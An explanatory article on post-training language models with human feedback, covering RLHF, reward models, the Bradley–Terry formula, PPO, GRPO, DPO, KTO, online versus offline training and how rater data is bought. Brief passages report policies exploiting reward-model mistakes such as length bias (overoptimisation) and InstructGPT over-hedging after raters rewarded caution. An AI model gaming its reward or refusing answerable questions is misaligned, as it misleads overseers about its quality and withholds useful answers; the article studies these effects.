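# Post-training with human feedback and its dependence on human data

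## What is post-training with human feedback?

Post-training with human feedback means training a language model on people's judgements of its answers after it has learned to predict text. Developers call the text-prediction phase pretraining and all later training post-training, which is meant to shape how the model behaves and what it can do. The best-known method for training on human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of two answers is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI made the method standard with InstructGPT in 2022, the year it also released ChatGPT.

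### A model that only predicts text

A pretrained model, or base model, takes a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Picking a token, adding it to the passage and repeating the step produces a continuation. Base models are usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and documents, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). The model continues a request like any other text, because nothing in this procedure marks it as something to fulfil.

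Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's large base model, a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, including one about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. This is a sensible prediction, because a page that contains one writing exercise often contains several. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 continues a prompt as if it appeared on a random web page. The post-trained model instead began the story, with a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine. The researchers chose this prompt to show the contrast, but they did not choose among the outputs.

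GPT-3 could often do such tasks with extra effort from the user, such as putting a few answered examples before the request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as unlocking abilities the model already had. Base models have since become more flexible, as Lambert notes, so a current one might not fail on the frog example.

### Why developers ask people

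In reinforcement learning, the learner tries something, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. The rules of a video game can supply that number, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition often meets it without doing what the programmer wanted.

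Developers also have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists problems with relying on this method alone. Good examples are slow and expensive to write, and a fixed set does not adapt when requirements change. Qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity also have no single correct answer to copy. Comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

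Lambert's lecture gives the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer reports that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969". The other tells the child that people built a special rocket, walked around on the Moon and came home safely. Most adults can pick the better answer in seconds, including many who would struggle to write it. This advantage of judging over writing depends on the judge being able to see which answer is better, which is a safe assumption here but not for a long mathematical proof.

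### The stages in outline

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Raters, whom developers pay to write or judge answers, write responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. SFT has to come early because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on post-training, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed in the same way, so the reward never varied and the model had nothing to learn from. After training on a few hundred well-formed examples, the model succeeded on some attempts, and the same reward then worked.

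Next, the model writes two or more answers to one prompt, and a rater marks which is best. Each of these records is called a comparison, and a collection of them is called preference data.

The developers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Training adjusts it to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred than to the ones they rejected.

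In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into odd text that exploits mistakes in the reward model, so the score rises while the answers get worse, a problem called overoptimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method that needs less compute, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

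Human raters take no part in the reinforcement learning stage. The reward model, trained on a limited set of their judgements, scores as many answers as the developers choose to generate, and any mistake it has learned can affect all of those scores. In commercial practice, developers also repeat the sequence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the preference data, the prompts and the reward models.

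### Robots and Atari games, 2017

RLHF was used on simulated robots and video games before language models. Researchers had already trained agents (programs that act in an environment) on human ratings, but mostly in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to do the same with deep neural networks, which may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to watch. So they had people judge a small sample of the agent's behavior and used those judgments to train a reward function that rated the rest.

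"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used human feedback to train agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. All the tasks already had a score, which the team hid from the agent and kept for measuring results. On the Atari screens, they blacked out the score display. For most tasks, the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description. A contractor saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened, marked a tie, or said it was impossible to tell. Each choice took three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent practised, and the next clips came from the agent's latest behaviour.

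On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the agents close to the level of agents trained on the true score. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most games, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than agents trained with the same algorithm on the true score. An untrained agent rarely passes another car, and the contractors gave credit for getting near one. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

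People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. In the Atari experiments, they compared 5,500 pairs of clips. Each clip lasted 25 time steps, so the comparisons covered 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or about half of 1%. The researchers estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

The researchers also tried behaviours for which no score existed. Using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. This is better evidence that the method serves its purpose, because the benchmark tasks already had a scoring formula.

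When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Human error cannot explain this result, because a program that read the true score made the comparisons in this test. The comparisons were accurate, but they covered only the agent's early play, and its play had since changed.

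### InstructGPT, 2022

Lambert dates the first use of RLHF on language models to 2019. Early work dealt with narrow tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied RLHF to whatever customers typed. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. They started from three GPT-3 models, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

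Most of the prompts in the later stages came from customers testing an earlier version of the model in OpenAI's web interface. The raters wrote most of the prompts for the examples themselves, because few people were yet giving language models plain instructions.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
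| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | No judgements |

A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the reward model learned from far more comparisons than prompts.

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of cases, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. By OpenAI's figures, the post-training used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining.

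The team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections lean towards tasks with a checkable answer, such as classification, but nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for free writing, where automatic scoring was weakest and human feedback had its advantage.

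Raters preferred the small model's answers to customers' prompts, but this does not make it the more capable or knowledgeable model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger versions improved. InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. If so, the reward model had learned the raters' habit of favouring cautious answers along with their judgement.

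### Where human feedback sits in 2026

The InstructGPT recipe is now used mostly as part of longer recipes. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, replaces the reward model. Published recipes tend to put RLVR before RLHF. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by four stages of reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning before the final stage uses mathematics, puzzles, code and simulated environments, and a short RLHF phase for chat comes at the end. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages and also ends with RLHF, which is used only for open-ended quality that no strict check can measure.

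Some developers leave out RLHF. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its reinforcement learning data had a clear automatic test of correctness, so a reward model would only have added noise. *What Broke &amp; Why* says more generally that preference training is good at shaping taste but poor at improving correctness, and that teams working on reasoning or agents often skip it. Lambert said in March 2026 that work on human preferences was continuing, but far more slowly than the rest of the field and with less attention.

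These documents do not cover the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they only partly show what the largest companies do. The label "RLHF" is also not a reliable sign of how much people contribute. Lambert points out that much of the feedback in stages with that label now comes from AI models.

### Four limits on human judgements

When training uses people's judgements, the result depends on their number, freshness, reliability and coverage. Number is the most obvious constraint, because every comparison takes a person's time, and a reward model trained on too few comparisons has little basis for scoring an unfamiliar answer.

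Comparisons are fresh if the answers people judged resemble those the policy gives now. As training changes the policy, its answers start to differ from the ones raters saw, and the old comparisons become less relevant. The Pong agent went wrong despite having thousands of comparisons, because it lacked recent ones. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep gathering comparisons on the current best model and retrain the reward model on them, although most of their own comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

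Reliability is whether a judgement is correct, and whether another rater would have made the same one. To allow for error, Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that people answer at random 10% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

Coverage is the range of people whose preferences the data include and the kinds of request they include. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Another 30,000 rankings from the same 40 people on similar prompts would have doubled the amount of data but barely changed its coverage.

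## How do human judgements change the model?

A comparison records only which of two answers a rater chose, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Developers usually get these numbers from comparisons by using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They use it to train reward models, and DPO, which has no separate reward model, relies on it too.

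### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people choose A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A leads by 1, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3. Papers abbreviate the right-hand side as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

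Adding 100 to every answer's score changes none of these predictions. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore reveal only differences between scores. A score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and developers often shift the scores so that they average zero. Raters also compare only answers to the same prompt, so the data cannot show whether an answer that scores 2 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

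To train the reward model, developers need a measure of how badly it predicted each choice. This measure is the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In this formula x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the answer the rater rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one. This gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would be −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training averages the loss over all the comparisons and adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it. A choice to which the model gave a low probability changes the scores more than one to which it gave a high probability, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

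Disagreement between raters keeps the gap between the two scores moderate. If 100 people judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 73 choices but increase it by more on the other 27. If a pair has only one judgement, its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The reward model then has to estimate the strength of the preference from similar pairs.

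The reward model calculates a score for each answer instead of storing one. It turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Liu and colleagues report that the list has 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Two answers with similar features get similar scores, so a human judgement about one also affects the other's score.

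### What the formula assumes about people

The Bradley–Terry model puts all answers to a prompt on one scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so A is about 2 above C and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although someone who weighs accuracy in one comparison and friendliness in the next could easily produce one.

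The formula also assumes that all raters share the same scores and are equally prone to inconsistent choices. A 73% preference could come from raters who each waver between the answers, or from two groups with settled, opposite views, one nearly three times the size of the other. The formula treats these cases alike, which matters when developers pool judgements from people who disagree.

Finally, the amount of randomness depends only on the score gap. If two answers are one point apart, raters should choose the lower-scored one equally often whether the answers are jokes or long proofs, and whether the rater is an expert or a tired beginner. Some researchers relax this assumption by giving each rater a reliability number that multiplies the gap. With a gap of 1, a rater with a reliability of 2 chooses the higher-scored answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 chooses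 it 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues note that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others, so newer versions let the number vary with the prompt.

### How closely should the model follow the scores?

Once the reward model exists, developers want the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in this form:

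maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy is π, the reference model is π_ref, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. Developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

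This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π_opt, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with higher scores gain probability and the others lose it. This policy is the solution because the objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the KL term depends on the policy, and the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when the policy equals π_opt.

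For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. The better answer scores 1 and the other scores 0. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so the best policy gives the better answer 7.39/8.39 of the time, or 88%. Its objective value is 0.72. Always giving the better answer would reduce the value to 0.65, because the added penalty would outweigh the added reward, and keeping the reference policy would give 0.50. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for the better answer is exp(10), about 22,000, and the best policy gives that answer 99.995% of the time.

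A score gap of 1 is a fairly weak preference, since people would choose the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time. If the two answers start out equally likely, a policy trained with β = 0.1 gives the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 attempts. The table shows the same effect for other preferences, with the same starting point.

| Share of choices for the better answer | Score gap | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
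|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 73% | 1 | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 88% | 2 | 88% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |

The policy reproduces the split among the choices only at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it raises their odds to the tenth power, so a preference of 55 to 45 becomes 88 to 12. This may be fine if the 55% reflects a real difference in quality. But a reward model trained on too few comparisons can easily be wrong by 0.2, the difference in reward that corresponds to a 55 to 45 split, and training amplifies an error of that size just as much. If the error favours something that many answers share, such as length or caution, training pushes all of them the same way, and overoptimisation begins with mistakes like this.

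The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives the better answer only 1% of the time, the best policy gives it 7% of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model never appears, however high its score. Values of β are hard to compare between projects because β enters the solution only through the ratio r/β. If one reward model's scores are twice as far apart as another's, β must be twice as large to give the same result.

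### One training step with PPO

Developers cannot calculate the best policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to approach the best policy from sampled answers. InstructGPT and most other early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the following steps, shown here with made-up numbers.

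1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the training program stores the probability of every token in it.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the penalty, β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Suppose an answer scores 2.0, the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the reference model, and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.7.
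3. A value function, a network trained alongside the policy, estimates the reward to expect. If it expected 1.2, the answer did 0.5 better than expected. This difference is the advantage.
4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It limits each change by comparing the new probability of a token with the stored one. If the allowed range is 20% either way, a token that had a probability of 0.30 earns nothing extra for rising above 0.36.
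5. After a few updates on the same batch, the policy writes new answers and the steps begin again.

This description treats the answer as a whole, but PPO estimates the advantage for each token. The limit in step 4, called clipping, applies to one batch, so the policy can still change a lot over thousands of batches. The KL penalty restrains the total change.

Subtracting the expected reward makes training steadier. Without it, training could reinforce a mediocre answer to an easy prompt more than an excellent answer to a hard one. Estimating the expected reward requires another large network, in addition to the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

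Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the value function. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the program subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward to get its advantage. Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3, so their advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. If all the answers earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

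Both PPO and GRPO work with either a reward model or the automatic checks of RLVR.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works in reverse. Given a reward, it produces the best policy, so given a policy, it shows which reward that policy would be best for. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

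The last term is still impossible to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that language models can calculate. Putting it into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the best one, gives the DPO loss:

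loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Each β log(π/π_ref) term acts as an implicit score, which is high when the policy has become more likely to generate an answer than the reference model was. Training requires the comparisons and these two models, and the policy doesn't generate any answers during training.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit scores are zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between the scores at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the predicted preference rises only to 53%. To reach 73%, training must change the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000, as in the example with two answers. DPO can therefore turn a weak preference into near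 certainty, just as PPO can.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the implicit scores rank the rejected answer higher. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Some developers add a term that directly rewards the chosen answer. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from this, but in their runs the chosen answers had not become much less likely without the term.

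Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did as well as PPO or better and was much simpler to run. They started from the same objective and model of choice, so DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumptions about people. A variant, IPO, drops the assumption that each answer has its own score, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

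### Single labels and other kinds of feedback

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but much everyday feedback concerns only one, as when a user presses a thumbs-down button. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from such single labels. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

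KTO uses an implicit score like DPO's, s = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It compares s with a reference point, z, instead of with the score of a second answer. z estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. An answer labelled good has the value σ(β(s − z)), and one labelled bad has the value σ(β(z − s)). Training increases these values, which pushes the scores of good answers above z and those of bad answers below it. Developers can give the two labels different weights, which helps when one is much more common than the other.

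KTO and DPO respond differently to labels that contradict the policy. In KTO, the curve of σ is flat at both ends, so an answer that the policy strongly favours but a person labelled bad has little effect. In DPO, a pair has the most effect when the policy ranks it in the opposite order to the person. KTO is therefore less affected by mistaken labels, but it also learns less from correct labels when the policy is wrong.

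| Method | Feedback it uses | Does the policy write new answers during training? | What it needs besides the policy and reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Any numerical reward | Yes | A reward model or automatic check, and a value function |
| GRPO | Any numerical reward, for several answers to each prompt | Yes | A reward model or automatic check |
| DPO | Pairs of answers with a preference | No | Nothing |
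| KTO | Single answers with a good or bad label | No | Nothing |

Developers can convert some kinds of feedback into others. They can split a ranking into pairs, and a reward model trained on pairs produces numerical rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues made pairs for mathematics by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one, and skipped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. Developers can also split a pair into one answer labelled good and one labelled bad, but this loses information, because the rejected answer may have been nearly as good. None of these methods can use a written complaint as it stands, and training on users' replies needs other techniques.

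### Does it help to train on new answers?

PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the policy learns from answers it has just written. Standard DPO is offline and learns from a fixed dataset. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes two general difficulties with offline learning: the dataset may cover too few possible situations, and it may not match the behaviour of the policy that developers want.

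DPO can also run online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair for the DPO loss. This brings back the reward model that DPO had removed, but not the value function. It requires no new human judgements, because "online" in this research means that the answers are new, and a reward model usually judges them.

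Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the options on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They varied how often the model that wrote the answers received the latest parameters. For open-ended requests, they took prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and scored the answers with a publicly available reward model. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. The AlpacaEval columns below show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length. Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

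| Training | AlpacaEval, older GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 81.6% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO, new parameters at every update | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the answers were newly generated. Updating the model ten times before generating new answers did little harm. In mathematics even 100 updates did no harm, but the researchers found that interval too unstable for open-ended requests.

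These figures come from one starting model, and AI judges scored the open-ended answers. The reward model was also biased towards longer answers, which the policy exploited, so the researchers had to allow for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. Online DPO on the open-ended prompts alone helped the model win more comparisons but reduced its Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

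### Where the advantage comes from

The advantage of online training over DPO is puzzling, because both can start from the same human comparisons of responses. A reward model can provide only what it learned from those comparisons, so one might expect DPO to learn as much from them directly.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared the two approaches using the same loss and changing only the source of the answers. On four public datasets, online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and it reached a higher peak. Neither a wider range of answers nor better answers in the fixed collection accounted for the difference, and larger policies did not remove it. Offline policies were better at picking the preferred answer from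 a pair, but they wrote worse answers. Using a fixed collection of answers close to what the starting model would write helped offline training.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. As the policy improves, its own answers become a better sample of the region it still needs to learn about. A learner limited to answers from the starting model gets no such improvement, and in the paper's analysis it can need exponentially more data. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the practical point that new answers expose ranking mistakes a fixed set would hide, but only among the answers the policy writes, so any kind of answer it never tries stays outside the training data.

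Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that iterative training benefits from its separate reward model as well as from new answers. They took a public collection of prompts and answers and used a large reward model to determine all the preferences, so that they knew the true scores. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with offline DPO, and with an iterative version that collected new answers in three rounds. The iterative version won an average of 72.7% of comparisons against the starting model's answers and the preferred answers in the data, while offline DPO won 63.3%. Training took 2.67 hours for the iterative version and 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

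A reward model built from the same starting network predicted the true preferences better than DPO's implicit scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because DPO's implicit score has too much freedom. It depends on the probability of every token, which the model calculates using a separate set of weights for each word in the vocabulary, while a reward model's last layer has only one set. When they flipped labels at random, the DPO model could memorise them but the reward model could not.

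They also tried a compromise, in which the policy wrote no new answers but learned from the original comparisons and the reward model's estimate of how strong each preference was. It won 68.0% of comparisons. This made up about half of the difference between offline and iterative DPO, which suggests that the reward model and the new answers each contributed. Tang and colleagues had found little connection between predicting preferences well and writing good answers, but they compared policies with one another, while Zhang and colleagues compared a policy with a separate reward model.

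### When offline training is the better choice

An online method trains on its reward model's labels, so it loses its advantage if the reward model is bad enough. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30% of the preferences reversed, iterative DPO still won more comparisons than offline DPO, 54.4% against 49.1%. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO won 11.3% and offline DPO won 37.6%. The iterative version's win rate fell over the three rounds, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, because the reward model gave confident but unreliable labels to new answers. This is an extreme test, since reversing 45% of the preferences leaves almost no information in the data, but it shows that collecting more answers can amplify a reward model's errors.

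Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically by analysing what happens when a network is too limited to represent what it should learn. If the reward model can represent people's true scores but the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO, and DPO may not catch up even with new answers. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well because it avoids the reward model's faulty scores. If both have the same limitations, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

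Those results assume unlimited data. Shi and colleagues found that when comparisons are limited, DPO can need more of them than a reward model does. DPO trains a policy, which chooses one token at a time and so has to learn how promising every unfinished answer is, while a reward model only has to score finished ones. In their constructed example, an answer has d features and people care about only k of them. With n comparisons, the error of a well-designed reward model shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, but DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d/n. The answers in this example are two tokens long, so it proves that a large difference is possible but doesn't show that one is typical. In a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model also predicted preferences better than DPO when data was limited.

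This may also explain why early comparisons gave conflicting results. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's original success against PPO partly to the weak reward model used by Rafailov and colleagues, a small network trained only briefly. In later studies with better reward models, PPO did better.

Cost can still lead developers to train on a fixed dataset instead of online. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an AI agent for long research tasks, where each new attempt requires many steps and online training is expensive. Its developers had the model attempt each task several times before training, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and used DPO on about 21,000 of these pairs. The pairs stayed fixed during training, but they started out close to the model's own behaviour because it had written all the attempts itself.

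## Who gives the feedback, and what does it cost?

Developers of the best-known language models get most of their human preference data from professional raters, usually through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The vendors recruit and pay the raters and deliver their judgements to the developer. Lambert's RLHF book describes one of these purchases from start to finish, drawing on his experience of buying human data at Hugging Face. His example is a contract of about $500,000 with six weeks of deliveries, which he considers small. The book reflects one practitioner's experience in a market that was changing quickly.

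### Placing the order

A developer starts by choosing a vendor, unless it hires raters itself. Vendors can organise only a limited number of suitable people, so they choose their customers too. They favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Lambert compares the search for a vendor to the scramble for Nvidia's chips, in which it helps to know someone. Some vendors discount the first batches to win repeat business. Lambert says that vendors have repeatedly delivered what they had agreed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

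The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions for the raters, which are long documents that set priorities and cover awkward cases. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, contractors received a definition of each quality they had to rate, criteria for every level of the scale, and some rated examples.

Timing is harder to arrange. Developers have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, because vendors schedule their people much as AI companies schedule jobs on a computing cluster. Developers want raters to judge answers from their current model, so that model has to be running when the raters start. If it is late, developers cannot easily postpone the collection. The software that processes the judgements also has to be ready, or the data may be out of date before anyone can use it.

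### What the rater sees

A typical screen shows a conversation and two possible next replies, and the rater picks one. Anthropic's early version, from 2022, also let raters add notes and rate the whole conversation.

On most screens, raters mark how much better the chosen reply is. On a common five-point scale, 1 means that reply A is much better, 3 is a tie, and 5 means that reply B is much better. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater who saw no real difference between the replies had to pick 4 or 5. Developers usually reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a 5 from that rater counts as much as an 8 from someone who strongly preferred reply B.

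Raters can also score each reply separately, for example from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep these scores as extra information. If both replies in a comparison contain errors, the rater picks the less faulty one, and the model can still learn from the difference.

When raters judge every turn of a long conversation, it normally continues from the reply they chose, so the person writing the messages also has to judge the replies during the conversation. Lambert reports that the researcher John Schulman wondered whether one person should do both jobs. People who judge replies to their own messages may reward flattery. Separating the jobs would avoid this but make long conversations impractical to collect.

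Buyers can also pay several people to judge the same pair. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used three to five raters per comparison, averaged the three scores that agreed most, and rounded the result. Suppose five raters gave 4, 4, 5, 1 and 2 on a five-point scale. The three closest scores average 4.3, which rounds to 4, so the two raters who preferred the other reply don't affect the result. The method filters out careful raters in the minority along with careless ones.

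### Six weeks of deliveries

The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. In the first weeks, buyer and vendor calibrate by comparing the results with what the buyer wanted and adjusting the goals and the method. The buyer expects to throw away a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. An inexperienced team may see no improvement by then, but the contract continues, and raters keep judging answers from a model the team does not trust. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that is never used in a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of business.

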